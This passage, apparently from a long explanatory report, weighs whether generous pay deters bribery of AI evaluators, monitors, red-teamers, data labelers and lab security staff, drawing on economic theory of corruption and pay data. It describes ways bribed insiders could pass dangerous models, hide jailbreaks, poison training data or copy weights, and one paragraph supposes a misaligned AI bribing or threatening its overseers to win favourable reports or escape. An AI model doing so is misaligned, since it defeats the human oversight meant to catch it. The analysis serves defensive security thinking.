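# Can generous pay protect AI oversight staff from bribery and insider threat?

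## Who oversees AI systems, who might bribe them, and what they earn

AI oversight staff are the people who keep artificial intelligence systems safe or secure. They test models before release, monitor how people use them afterwards, prepare the examples models learn from, and guard the computers and buildings that hold the models. People in each of these jobs could allow a dangerous system into use or let a valuable one be stolen, which gives outsiders a reason to bribe them.

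Generous pay is an old way to discourage misconduct by people in positions of trust, on the theory that someone who earns more than they could elsewhere has more to lose by misbehaving. Governments have tried it with police officers and officials, and most of the evidence on whether it works comes from those groups, hospitals and ordinary firms. Hardly anyone has studied the bribery of AI staff directly, so the relevance of this evidence depends largely on how closely their jobs, their pay and the people who might bribe them resemble those in the older cases.

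### The work, and how someone could corrupt it

Evaluators and monitors judge how a model behaves. Evaluators run tests, usually before release, to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, such as helping an amateur break into a computer network. A corrupt evaluator would pass a dangerous model, perhaps by choosing tests it was sure to pass. Monitors watch a model in use and follow up signs of abuse. A corrupt monitor would close an alert that needed further investigation. Senior people rely on this work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells applicants in the job advertisement *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* that what they build will inform decisions at the company's highest levels.

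Red-teamers deliberately attack an AI system to find dangerous behaviour or weaknesses before others do. Some work for the British government's AI Security Institute, whose *Misuse Red Team* was hiring until the end of September 2026. The team invents new attacks on leading models, builds software that carries them out automatically, and shares its findings with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute's staff also get access to several models before release. A corrupt red-teamer could hide a test result, sell it, or both. A reliable way past a model's safeguards is worth money to anyone who wants to misuse the model, and it stays valuable until the developer learns of it.

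Data labelers write, rate or correct the examples that developers use to train or test a model. A bribed labeler could deliberately mislabel them. Marking harmful answers as good, often enough and in the right places, might push a model towards giving such answers, or might plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. How much one labeler among many could achieve is uncertain, but the AI Security Institute lists attacks of this kind, and defences against them, among its research projects.

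Lab security staff guard networks, premises and colleagues. The most valuable thing they protect is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. A security engineer could copy the weights or lend a password to someone who will, and a guard could let an intruder into the building. An investigator could do damage by failing to act. The investigator described in Anthropic's job listing *Insider Risk Investigator* sorts through alerts, reads logs, interviews employees and tracks outsiders who target them, so bribing that person could keep other employees' bribes hidden.

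Some of these acts are much easier to detect than others. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and in a study of how to protect them, the American research organisation RAND (2024) expected that size to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. But an evaluator bribed to find nothing files the same report as one who honestly found nothing. Much of the corruption open to evaluators, monitors and red-teamers consists of leaving something undone, which is hard to tell from bad luck or mediocre work.

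### Bribery and its neighbours

Bribery means giving or promising someone something of value so that they will breach a duty of their job. Insider threat is the broader risk that someone with authorised access will harm the organisation, for money or any other reason. Having access does not make every use of it legitimate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats an employee who passes a secret to an outsider as acting without authorisation, even if the employee was allowed to see it.

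Several kinds of loss resemble bribery. An employee who steals on their own account takes the material without an offer from anyone and finds a buyer or a use for it later. An ideological leaker acts from conviction and may want no money. Coercion replaces the payment with a threat against the employee or their family. Lawful poaching, in which a rival hires the person, breaches no duty unless the recruit brings secrets along. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after a year.

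A pay rise protects against some of these risks more than others. It gives someone considering a bribe or a theft more to lose, and it makes a rival's offer less attractive. It is much less clear how it would influence someone whose family is under threat, or someone who believes the public ought to know what the company is hiding.

In practice recruiters mix the methods. RAND stresses that adversaries need not reveal who they are or what they want. They can pose as anyone and fit the story to the target, for example by telling an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast about a scheme to slow it down. The employee may also not recognise a bribe, which might be presented as payment for trying out a new product. Or the adversary might ask for one small irregular favour, such as copying a file, and then threaten to report it unless the employee keeps cooperating, which turns bribery into extortion.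 This complicates the case for high pay, which depends on employees weighing a bribe against their salary, because someone who thinks the money is a consulting fee is not making that comparison.

Salary has almost no effect on two other sources of insider risk. Capable adversaries sometimes train people before they apply for a sensitive job, so the employer hires an agent whom the adversary already pays. And according to RAND, a large part of insider risk comes from employees who mean no harm but make mistakes.

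### Who might pay, and how much they could spend

A state might want the weights of a leading model, the methods behind it, or a backdoor in a system that its rivals depend on. It might also pay to learn about unfixed weaknesses that red-teamers have found. Criminals would want things they can use or resell, above all a working method for defeating safeguards, or weights they can run without safeguards. RAND notes that once a thief has the weights, running the model without restrictions is cheap, even though training it was expensive. Figures circulating at the time put training costs at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

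Competitors probably have more use for methods than for weights. A company would struggle to sell a rival's stolen model openly, but it could use a stolen training technique in its own next model with little fear of detection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that such a technique is worth little to anyone without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, though a thief who lacks these can sell it to someone who has them. Where outside bodies test a model, its developer might also offer bribes, since it gains most directly from a pass.

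In principle, an AI system could also try to bribe the staff who oversee it. A system with aims its makers did not intend would benefit from a favourable test report, an inattentive monitor or a copy of its weights outside the lab, and it might have money, information or a threat it could use to get them.

There are at least rough budgets for the human bribers. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts, two of them specialists in insider threat, and sorted attacks into five classes by the attackers' resources. Attackers in each class can do everything that those in lower classes can. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the classes and budgets in their study of how to protect the know-how behind AI models.

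| Class | Who typically operates at this level | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Foreign intelligence agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
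| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders are in class 3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate, although they have far less money and far more access. That placement fits an employee who acts alone better than one who is bribed, because a bribed employee's access is combined with the briber's budget. A state could spend class 5 money on bribing a class 3 insider. State operations are also common, and the leading countries can each run more than a hundred routine class 4 operations a year.

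The newer study differs from the earlier one more on human methods than on money. The 2024 list of 38 ways to steal weights already included bribery, extortion and planted job candidates. The 2026 list, with 44 entries, adds seduction, former employees and elicitation, which means coaxing information out of someone in conversation. The experts behind the earlier list disagreed widely about how feasible the human methods were, though they generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted for the newer study rated human methods as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including hobbyists.

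That rating reflects the judgement of about twenty people, and it concerns know-how, which can be passed on in conversation, unlike model weights. It also covers employees who talk too freely at a conference without being paid for it. The rating is good evidence that security specialists worry about people at least as much as about software, but it does not show how often anyone has tried to bribe an AI evaluator.

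### What oversight staff earn

Published pay varies roughly tenfold across these jobs. The table gives salary bands from recent job advertisements for three of the four groups. One of the advertisements is Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), for a job that involves attacking the company's own products. The last row gives the average cost of an Anthropic employee across all roles.

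| Group | Post | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Research engineer, Frontier Red Team | $320,000 to $850,000 a year | Anthropic |
| Red-teamers, company | Red team engineer | $320,000 to $405,000 a year | Anthropic |
| Red-teamers, government | Misuse red team, all levels | £65,000 to £145,000 a year, plus pension | AI Security Institute |
| Lab security staff | Insider risk investigator | $245,000 to $305,000 a year | Anthropic |
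| All staff, for comparison | Average in the third quarter of 2026 | $106,920 a month | Kabir |

The average in the last row, which Kabir took from the company's updated prospectus for its stock-market listing, comes to about $1.28 million a year. This is well above the top of every advertised band, so stock and other benefits presumably account for much of it. It is a poor guide to what any one red-teamer takes home because it combines all occupations, measures a cost to the company, and covers a single quarter shortly before a listing, which may not be typical. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, estimates an offer price of $70 to $78 per ordinary share, the first public price for the stock. The company also plans a special class of shares for employees, but these carry only limited votes and no economic rights, so they add nothing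 to pay.

The British figures are much lower. The AI Security Institute pays a civil-service base salary of £39,850 to £74,605 plus a technical allowance, which at the top level makes up nearly half of the total. The employer's pension contribution, 28.97 per cent of base salary, adds about £11,500 to £21,600. Even with the pension, the best-paid member of the team earns far less than the bottom of Anthropic's range for a red-teamer, who may be testing the same model.

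The table omits data labelers because neither the filing nor the advertisements cover them. AI companies commonly hire them through outside contractors, so even a lab that pays its engineers very well may have no direct say in what its labelers earn. Labelers are commonly paid by the hour or by the task, and their work ranges from simple tagging to physicians correcting medical answers, so no single rate would describe the group.

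Comparing these salaries with the attackers' budgets suggests a limit to what pay can do. A class 2 hacker's entire $10,000 budget equals about two days of an average Anthropic employee's cost. A class 3 budget of $1 million is less than one year of that cost, but would cover a junior British red-teamer's salary for about a decade. A class 4 budget equals nearly eight years of the Anthropic average, and a class 5 budget almost eight hundred. Better pay might plausibly make staff too expensive for a petty criminal to bribe. No salary could outbid a determined state, so if pay protects against states at all, it must do so without matching the bribe.

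Highly paid staff do not necessarily lose much financially if they are dismissed. An engineer on $400,000 loses little by leaving if another lab would hire them next week for the same money. The AI Security Institute's staff include former Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind employees, some of whom could presumably earn more by going back. A corrupt employee risks losing the wage premium, the amount by which their pay exceeds what they could earn elsewhere, which cannot be determined from job advertisements. Dismissal can also limit future employment. The British civil service bars people for five years if it has dismissed them for internal fraud.

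The question is whether raising the pay for a given post, such as an evaluator's or a guard's, lowers the chance that whoever holds it will take a bribe, if the bribe on offer, the checks on the work and the punishment for corruption all stay the same. Higher pay could change how the same person behaves, or it could attract and keep a different sort of person, and either effect would count.

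## The economic theory: how a wage premium deters a bribe, and when it cannot

The standard theory of pay and bribery comes from *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974), which considers how to pay police officers, inspectors and other enforcers whom lawbreakers would like to bribe. In this theory, an employee who takes a bribe risks losing their job. That risk is a weak deterrent if the job pays no better than the alternatives, or if the employee will almost certainly get away with it. The theory yields a formula for how much extra pay it takes to keep someone honest, and for many bribes that amount is more than any employer would pay.

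### The condition for honesty

An evaluator earns a wage w and is offered a bribe b to pass a dangerous model. If the evaluator accepts, the employer detects the bribe with probability p. It then confiscates the money and dismisses the evaluator, who earns only the outside option v. Otherwise, the evaluator keeps both the wage and the bribe. An honest evaluator earns w for certain.

The algebra here follows Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, a set of slides for an economics course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On average, taking the bribe yields pv + (1 − p)(w + b), so honesty pays at least as well when

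w ≥ pv + (1 − p)(w + b).

Subtracting (1 − p)w from both sides leaves pw ≥ pv + (1 − p)b. Subtracting pv and dividing by p then gives the Becker and Stigler condition:

w − v ≥ b(1 − p)/p.

The left side is the wage premium, and the right side is the bribe multiplied by the odds of getting away with it. Those odds are 19 to 1 when the detection probability is 5 per cent and 1 to 1 when it is 50 per cent. The table shows the premium that each combination requires.

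| Detection probability | Bribe of $50,000 | Bribe of $1 million | Bribe of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4.95 million | $99 million | $990 million |
| 5% | $950,000 | $19 million | $190 million |
| 20% | $200,000 | $4 million | $40 million |
| 50% | $50,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| 90% | $5,600 | $111,000 | $1.1 million |

A $50,000 bribe is small by the standards of industrial espionage, yet deterring it takes a premium of $950,000 if the chance of detection is 5 per cent. Raising that chance to 50 per cent cuts the premium to $50,000. The last two columns correspond to the entire budgets that RAND assigned to a crime syndicate and to a routine operation by a foreign intelligence agency. Deterring a bribe as large as the intelligence agency's budget takes a premium of $10 million, even with a 50 per cent chance of detection.

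Good detection can therefore substitute for high pay. Rasmusen (1992), in *An Income-Satiation Model of Efficiency Wages*, uses this to explain why private security guards earn so little even though they can easily steal. In 1988 the median American guard made $273 a week, less than a labourer outside construction. Guards are the obvious suspects when something disappears, so employers catch them easily. An AI evaluator bribed to report no problems is much harder to catch.

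The condition assumes that the employer recovers the bribe. If the money is already in a relative's account abroad, the evaluator keeps it even after dismissal, and the corrupt choice yields b + pv + (1 − p)w on average. Honesty then requires

w − v ≥ b/p.

If an employee can keep the bribe after being caught, the premium needed to deter them is higher by exactly b, the size of the bribe, whatever the detection probability. This makes little difference when detection is rare. For a $50,000 bribe with a 5 per cent chance of detection, the premium rises from $950,000 to $1 million. At 90 per cent, however, it rises from about $5,600 to about $55,600. Someone who can hide the money well may therefore accept a bribe even while expecting the employer to find out.

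### Fines and prison

A fine F on detection makes the gamble worse in the same way that a larger premium does. The evaluator who loses now ends up with v − F, and repeating the steps above gives

w − v ≥ b(1 − p)/p − F.

Each dollar of fine replaces a dollar of premium. In the example, a $200,000 fine would reduce the $950,000 premium to $750,000, and a $950,000 fine would make the premium unnecessary. Fines achieve the same deterrence much more cheaply for the employer, because it pays the premium to every honest employee, while only corrupt employees pay fines. But nobody can pay a fine larger than what they own. Prison can deter beyond that limit. F in the formula then becomes the sum the employee would give up to avoid the sentence, which might be very large for a well-paid professional.

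But an employer can dismiss someone on evidence that would not convince a jury. If dismissal has probability p and conviction a smaller probability q, the required premium is (b(1 − p) − qF)/p. With the same $50,000 bribe, 5 per cent detection and a sentence as bad as losing $950,000, suppose one detected case in five ends in conviction, so that q is 1 per cent. The threat of prison then reduces the premium only from $950,000 to $760,000. The share of detected cases that end in conviction could be lower still for evaluators and monitors, because a prosecutor would have to prove that they missed a danger or closed an alert deliberately.

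### The premium as a stream of pay

Employers pay an evaluator's wage premium year by year, rather than as a lump sum of $950,000. A dismissed evaluator loses the remaining payments, so the relevant figure is their present value, which is what they are worth today after discounting later payments for the wait. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a premium of $300,000 a year is worth about $2.3 million over ten years and about $0.56 million over two.

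Under this condition, the largest bribe that a premium deters is the premium's present value times p/(1 − p). If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, the ten-year premium deters bribes of up to about $122,000 and the two-year premium deters bribes of up to about $29,000. At 50 per cent, each limit equals the premium's present value.

A generous salary deters bribery less when employees expect their job to end soon. They may be on a fixed-term contract or plan to found a company, and some evaluators may expect AI to take over their work within a couple of years. Slow detection has a similar effect, because employees lose no salary if a bribe is discovered after they have left. In the simplest version of the theory, employees steal in their last period of work because they have no future pay to lose.

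Deterrence depends on everything the employee expects to gain by staying, which can include later bribes. Olken's lecture describes a study by Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar of an Indian public-works programme in which officials put invented workers on the payroll. When fraud on projects that paid by the day became more lucrative, officials stole less from projects that paid by the amount of work done, apparently to protect the more valuable source. An official with a steady income from bribes thus has a perverse reason for restraint, which an engineer with one set of model weights to sell lacks.

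Someone who plans to take the bribe and flee to the briber's country will certainly lose the job, so the chance of detection no longer affects the decision. The bribe must exceed the full value of the wage premium by enough to compensate for exile. High pay therefore only sets a minimum bribe, which a well-funded state could pay.

### Why a high salary may contain little premium

The wage w matters in the condition only in combination with other terms. *Bureaucratic Politics and the Labor Market* (Peirce, 1981) makes the same point about government posts, whose value to the holder depends on the other jobs open to that person.

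Suppose an AI company pays a red-teamer $400,000 a year and a rival would pay $390,000. If the rival would still hire the red-teamer after a dismissal, the premium is $10,000 a year, worth about $77,000 over ten years. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, this deters bribes of up to about $4,000. Now suppose dismissal for corruption bars the red-teamer from the whole industry, leaving only jobs that pay $100,000. The premium rises to $300,000 a year with no change in salary. It is then worth $2.3 million over ten years and deters bribes thirty times as large.

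The outside option in the formula is therefore what a person could earn after being dismissed for corruption, which may be far less than an honest leaver could earn. Earnings fall this way only if other employers learn the reason for the dismissal, and a company that wants to avoid a scandal may let the person resign quietly. The British civil service's five-year ban makes the loss more certain, but only for civil-service jobs.

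Economists call pay above the market rate an efficiency wage when it is meant to give employees something to lose. Adam Smith had already observed that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workers because of the precious materials in their care. If every employer raises pay at once, the premium over other employers vanishes, and a dismissed worker could walk into another well-paid job. In the model from *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz, 1984), unemployment then replaces the premium as the deterrent. High wages reduce the number of workers firms want to hire, so dismissal leads to a spell without work, and fear of that spell keeps people diligent. The wage needed to prevent shirking rises when the unemployed find jobs faster. It also rises when jobs often end for unrelated reasons, because workers who expect to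 leave soon anyway have less to lose.

Higher pay may not strengthen the deterrent against bribery for AI staff whom rivals compete to hire. If the leading laboratories bid against each other for red-teamers, salaries and outside options rise together, and the wage premium may not grow at all.

A future employer can also act as the briber. According to Brezis and Weiss (1997), who studied regulators moving into the industries they had regulated, a job that pays more than the regulator could otherwise earn is an implicit bribe. The current salary does not counter it, because the regulator receives that salary whatever he decides. The arrangement may also be legal, in which case there is no offence to detect and no wage premium deters it. Brezis and Weiss do not conclude that such moves are always corrupt, since what regulators learn on the job makes them more productive in that industry than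 elsewhere. The same is true of a government evaluator who joins an AI laboratory.

### Bonds, forfeited pensions and rewards

A premium large enough to deter serious bribes is expensive, and it goes to every employee, including those who would never take one. Becker and Stigler proposed that employees fund the premium themselves by posting a bond of the same size when they are hired. The employer pays interest on the bond as extra salary, returns the bond if the employee retires honestly, and keeps it if the employee is dismissed for corruption. In the earlier example the bond is $950,000, which at 5 per cent adds $47,500 a year to the employee's pay. Over a whole career the employee receives no more than the market rate, but always has $950,000 to lose.

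Taken literally, this means an employer could secure honesty for almost nothing, saving on audits by cutting the detection probability towards zero and raising the bond to match. Olken objects that an employer holding large bonds has a reason to dismiss people without cause and keep the money. Any workable scheme therefore needs some real chance of detection, backed by evidence. Few people could raise $950,000 to start a job anyway, and Rasmusen notes that such entry fees are rare.

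In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (1989), Dickens, Katz, Lang and Summers asked why firms spend so much on monitoring their staff if large penalties can replace detection. The explanations they found most plausible were that the law restricts penalty clauses in employment contracts and that harsh punishment damages morale. Both also give a firm a reason to pay premium wages, because it cannot rely on penalties for the same deterrence.

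Deferred pay is a more practical kind of bond. The employee accepts less at first in exchange for rising wages or a pension that depends on good conduct. A pension also largely solves the last-period problem, because the employee can still lose it on the final day of work and, if the rules allow, afterwards. But the employer must be trustworthy too, because one that could break its promise would profit by dismissing people just before their deferred pay came due.

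Governments have used pensions in this way for decades. According to the law-review article *Pension Forfeiture*, the United States Congress passed the "Hiss Act" in 1954, after the perjury trial of the former official Alger Hiss. The act stripped federal employees of their pensions if they were convicted of treason or certain other offences. When the article appeared, nine states had similar laws for corruption-related crimes, and courts in New Jersey and New York also let pension boards cancel the benefits of employees dismissed for cause.

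A forfeiture rule deters only those who expect someone to apply it. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller's *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined the state's pension system for police and firefighters, in which benefits depend on honourable service, and found systemic weaknesses. The office referred lawyers to the state's attorney-ethics body for negotiating settlement agreements with improper terms. In the United States, the law also protects private-sector pensions from forfeiture for misconduct, so AI companies would have to rely on other deferred pay, such as unvested stock.

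Becker and Stigler's other remedy was to pay private enforcers by results. An enforcer who secured a conviction would keep the offender's fine, and one who failed would pay the defendant's legal costs. William Landes and Richard Posner replied in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that private enforcement is clearly better in fewer areas than Becker and Stigler believed. Any bonus for reporting a problem uses the same idea, because an inspector who gives up the bonus by staying silent will want a larger bribe.

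### How rewards can backfire

A reward for findings looks well suited to red-teamers and evaluators, whose most likely form of corruption is to report nothing. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, calculated how large such a reward has to be. In their model an enforcer has caught an offender who faces a fine f and would rather pay a bribe. The enforcer receives a reward r for reporting the offence. If the authorities discover the bribe, which happens with probability q, they cancel it and fine both sides. Bribery occurs whenever

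q × (the two fines for bribery added together) < f − r.

The right side is the pair's joint gain from silence, which is the fine the offender avoids minus the reward the enforcer gives up. If this gain exceeds the expected penalties for bribery, some bribe would make both better off. Suppose the fine f is $10,000, the fine for bribery is $10,000 on each side, and the authorities discover one bribe in ten. The expected penalties total $2,000, so bribery stops only when the reward reaches $8,000.

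The required reward therefore depends on what the offender would lose. If an AI developer would lose $50 million from a failed safety test, and the expected penalties for bribery are small, the evaluator's reward for reporting the failure would have to be close to $50 million.

Large rewards also tempt enforcers to report people who have done nothing wrong. An enforcer will frame an innocent person when the expected reward is larger than the expected punishment for framing. If the authorities expose one false report in ten and fine the enforcer $10,000, framing becomes worthwhile once the reward passes about $1,100. An enforcer who can credibly threaten to frame people can also extort money from them. In this example, any reward between $1,100 and $8,000 is too small to stop bribery but large enough to invite false accusations.

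Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best reward is either just low enough to deter framing, which leaves some bribery, or just high enough to deter bribery, which leaves some extortion. They also reach the odd result that extortion should go unpunished, because a penalty may lead enforcers to frame innocent people instead, which is worse. A red-teamer paid a large bonus per finding could similarly exaggerate a weakness or threaten a developer with a damaging report. But such a report is probably easier to check than an accusation against a person, because someone else can often rerun the attack.

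Their analysis also shows how the parties could make a corrupt deal credible. An offender might refuse to pay because the enforcer could take the money and then threaten to report the offence anyway. An inspector can remove this worry by agreeing not to gather the evidence. An AI evaluator offers the same assurance by never running the test that would reveal the offence.

Deterring bribery may also reduce inspectors' effort. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, modelled an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and has to work to find it. In their model, a higher penalty for corruption can increase pollution. One possible reason is that a corrupt inspector searches for violations in the hope of bribes, and searches less when a penalty removes that hope. Mookherjee and Png still conclude that society should eliminate bribes, because they are an inefficient way to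 motivate inspectors. Inspectors would then need another reward for effort. If an AI company pays a premium that depends only on avoiding dismissal, its monitors may refuse bribes but search only as hard as they must to keep their jobs.

### When tolerating corruption is cheaper

An employer may decide that paying enough to prevent bribery costs too much. In *Taxes and Bribery*, Besley and McLaren (1993) compared three wages a government could pay tax inspectors when it cannot tell honest applicants from dishonest ones. The reservation wage equals what inspectors could earn elsewhere, and it attracts both sorts. The efficiency wage is high enough that even dishonest inspectors refuse bribes. The capitulation wage is so low that only people who expect to take bribes will apply. With the capitulation wage, the government saves on salaries but loses tax revenue, and under some conditions it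 ends up with more money than if it had paid the efficiency wage.

Wadho (2012), in *Steal If You Need. Capitulation Wages with Endogenous Monitoring*, added the option of paying for better checks. When monitoring is expensive, the government in his model does best by capitulating. When it is cheaper, the government can prevent bribery by combining a wage premium with audits, or by auditing intensively without a premium. Efficiency wages become less useful as dishonesty spreads, because a corruptible inspector meets more taxpayers willing to bribe and so needs a larger premium to stay honest. In his account, pay has one advantage over audits, because it also influences who applies, while audits change only the incentives of people already in the job.

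Capitulation makes sense only if the employer can absorb the losses. A tax office can lose some revenue to bribes and still collect the rest, but a company cannot undo the theft of its model weights. If a dangerous model passes its tests, the harm may fall largely on outsiders, whose losses the company has less reason to count. Data labeling is closer to the tax case, because a company can give the same example to several labelers and discard answers that do not match. It might then reasonably pay ordinary wages and accept some dishonesty, provided the same person is not bribing all the labelers.

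The chance of detection may depend on how common corruption is, because honest colleagues report a bribe-taker and corrupt ones keep quiet. Olken illustrates this by setting the detection probability equal to the share of staff who are honest. If a share c is corrupt, the premium needed to deter a bribe b becomes b × c/(1 − c). With a $50,000 bribe and a $20,000 premium, staff do better by staying honest as long as fewer than about 29 per cent of colleagues are corrupt. Above that share, they do better by taking the bribe, and each person who does so makes detection less likely for the rest. Two offices with identical pay can therefore end up one mostly honest and the other mostly corrupt, and a temporary pay rise or crackdown can have a permanent effect if it moves an office across the threshold. In a small evaluation team, where a single colleague may be the only reviewer, one bribe could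 be enough to lower everyone else's chance of being caught.

### Needing the money less, and feeling fairly paid

High pay might also deter bribery without the threat of dismissal. Rasmusen proposes that it makes the bribe itself less attractive, because extra money matters less to someone who already has plenty, an effect he calls satiation. This requires at least part of the punishment to be something other than money, such as prison or disgrace, which hurts a rich person as much as a poor one. Satiation does not depend on fear of losing the job, so it could restrain an employee who is about to leave.

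In his numerical example, a worker could steal an amount equal to the market wage. Paying 1.15 times the market wage prevents the theft, while an employer who tolerates it can pay 0.78 times the market wage, because the chance to steal makes the job more attractive. The employer therefore pays 0.37 more to avoid losing 1. He also cites a 1971 experiment in Baltimore that gave released prisoners $60 a week while they looked for work, after which arrests for theft fell by 8 per cent. A similar programme in Georgia and Texas sharply reduced the payments for anyone who found a job, and it produced no overall fall in arrests. The participants in both programmes were very poor, so the results are weak evidence about engineers.

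Satiation should also work better against small bribes than large ones. Economists often assume that each doubling of income is worth the same to a person. On that assumption, a $50,000 bribe is worth less than a third as much to someone on $400,000 a year as to someone on $100,000. A $10 million bribe is worth about 70 per cent as much to the higher earner as to the lower, because both salaries are small next to it.

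Officials may also take bribes because they consider their pay unfair. A tax inspector in Pakistan had to spend 6,000 rupees a month of his own money on petrol, paper and postage for work. "Am I mad to pay it from my pocket?" he asked, in an official inquiry quoted by Wadho. In the theory Van Rijckeghem and Weder (1997) present in *Corruption and the Rate of Temptation*, officials take only enough bribes to bring their income up to what they consider a fair wage, even when taking more would profit them. The public may condone bribes to people the government plainly underpays and decline to help the police, which also lowers the probability of detection.

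If this theory is right, keeping officials honest costs much less than the Becker and Stigler condition implies, because an official on fair pay turns down even a large bribe and the employer doesn't need to match it. The two theories also differ on detection. Van Rijckeghem and Weder explain in *Bureaucratic Corruption and the Rate of Temptation* (2002) that more detection reduces corruption if officials weigh gains against penalties, but increases it if they are aiming for a fair income. Presumably an official who loses some bribes to the authorities has to take more of them to reach the same total.

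Higher pay may not make staff feel fairly treated, because people decide for themselves what is fair and their expectations can be high. A British government red-teamer may compare their salary with that of a counterpart at Anthropic. An engineer on $400,000 may compare it with the fortune of a colleague who joined two years earlier. Raising pay would remove a sense of unfairness only if it changed the result of these comparisons.

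### What the theory predicts

Rearranging the Becker and Stigler condition once more gives the detection probability above which honesty pays:

p ≥ b/(b + premium).

If the bribe is $50,000, raising the premium from $50,000 to $150,000 lowers the detection probability needed to deter it from 50 to 25 per cent. The pay rise therefore changes the behaviour only of employees whose chance of being detected lies between those two figures, because those below 25 per cent still take the bribe and those above 50 per cent were already refusing it. Pay should matter most at middling levels of detection and have little effect where detection is very rare or nearly certain. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, who studied hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, suggested that some comparisons find no link between pay and corruption because they include places where the checks are too weak, or too strong,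 for pay to make a difference.

The prediction for near-certain detection holds only if the employer recovers the bribe. If the employee can keep the bribe, a premium smaller than the bribe fails to deter it even when detection is certain, and pay continues to matter as the probability of detection rises to certainty.

A higher premium should deter large single bribes much less. For a bribe of $10 million, the same rise in the premium lowers the threshold only from 99.5 to 98.5 per cent, which changes almost nobody's decision. Studies of traffic police or clerks who take many small payments could therefore find a strong effect of pay that would not carry over to an engineer with model weights to sell. Corruption should also depend more on the premium than on the salary, and rise among people who expect to leave soon. The fair-wage theory instead predicts that raising pay to the level employees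 consider fair reduces corruption sharply, even where bribes are large, and that further rises achieve little.

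## Comparisons between countries: public pay and corruption

Governments differ widely in how well they pay officials, so one way to test the theory is to check whether countries that pay more have less corruption. Economists have made this comparison since the 1990s, with conflicting results. Several studies found that higher pay goes with less corruption, mainly in poor countries. Others found no link, and a few found more corruption where officials earned more.

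Each comparison needs a measure of officials' pay and a measure of corruption for every country. Researchers usually divide officials' pay by pay in manufacturing or the whole private sector, since the theory concerns what officials could earn elsewhere. Nobody has a count of bribes for dozens of countries, so nearly all researchers use a corruption perception index, a score built from the opinions of experts, business people or households.

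### The first estimates

Van Rijckeghem and Weder made what was, to their knowledge, the first estimate of how civil-service pay affects corruption. For developing countries, they compared the ratio of civil-service to manufacturing wages with an existing corruption index. In their 1997 working paper, they reported less corruption where officials earned relatively more. In their 2001 article, they compared country averages, controlled for many other differences, and found the same among low-income countries.

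The effect was moderate. Paying officials twice the private-sector average goes with a corruption score half a point lower on a scale from 0 to 6, according to the summary in *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption* (Demirgüç-Kunt, Lokshin and Kolchin, 2021). Eradicating corruption through pay alone would therefore take a very large rise. In a 2002 version of their study, Van Rijckeghem and Weder put the necessary wage at three to seven times the manufacturing wage. Le, de Haan and Dietzenbacher (2013), in *Do Higher Government Wages Reduce Corruption?*, attribute a figure of nineteen times to the 2001 article. Hardly any government pays even three times the manufacturing wage. In the survey data that Le and colleagues used, officials earned 1.3 times that wage on average, and 3.07 times at most.

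Neither theory of why pay matters fits these results well. Under the fair-wage theory, corruption should disappear well before officials earn three times as much as factory workers, while under the Becker and Stigler theory, pay should make little difference where bribes are far larger than salaries. Van Rijckeghem and Weder found a relationship between pay and corruption that was somewhere between these predictions, and their tests could not establish which theory was right.

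Other economists disagree about what the 2001 article found. Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis (2025), in *Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?*, list it among the studies that found no significant relationship between pay and corruption, presumably because they give more weight to regressions that the article's abstract does not describe.

Around the same time, Rauch and Evans (1999), in *Bureaucratic Structure and Bureaucratic Performance in Less Developed Countries*, studied pay alongside other features of civil services. They sent questionnaires to 231 experts and used 126 complete replies to describe the main economic ministries of 35 countries between 1970 and 1990. The experts rated how officials' pay compared with private pay and how it had changed. They also reported whether recruits had to pass an examination or hold a degree, and whether senior posts went to insiders.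 Rauch and Evans compared the answers with ratings of corruption and red tape that private agencies produce for investors, controlling for national income, education, and ethnic and linguistic diversity. Recruitment on merit made the most difference, followed by internal promotion and stable careers. Rauch and Evans could not clearly establish that salaries mattered.

Rauch and Evans's explanation is that officials who won their posts on merit tend to respect competence, and those who expect to spend a career together care what their colleagues think of them. They acknowledge a mismatch in the study, since the experts described a few powerful ministries while the investors' ratings covered the whole central government.

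Daniel Treisman's study from 2000 also found no significant link between pay and corruption, although Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues note that the sample was small. Ugo Panizza (2001) found no significant link in Latin America overall, but among formal-sector workers with little education, he found more corruption where the public sector's pay advantage was larger. Studies of so few countries could easily miss an effect as small as half a point, so these null results are weak evidence that pay has no effect.

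### Following the same countries over time

Finland and Honduras differ in their courts, newspapers and wealth as well as in what they pay officials. Later researchers therefore used fixed-effects regressions, which compare each country with itself in different years. This removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as a country's legal tradition.

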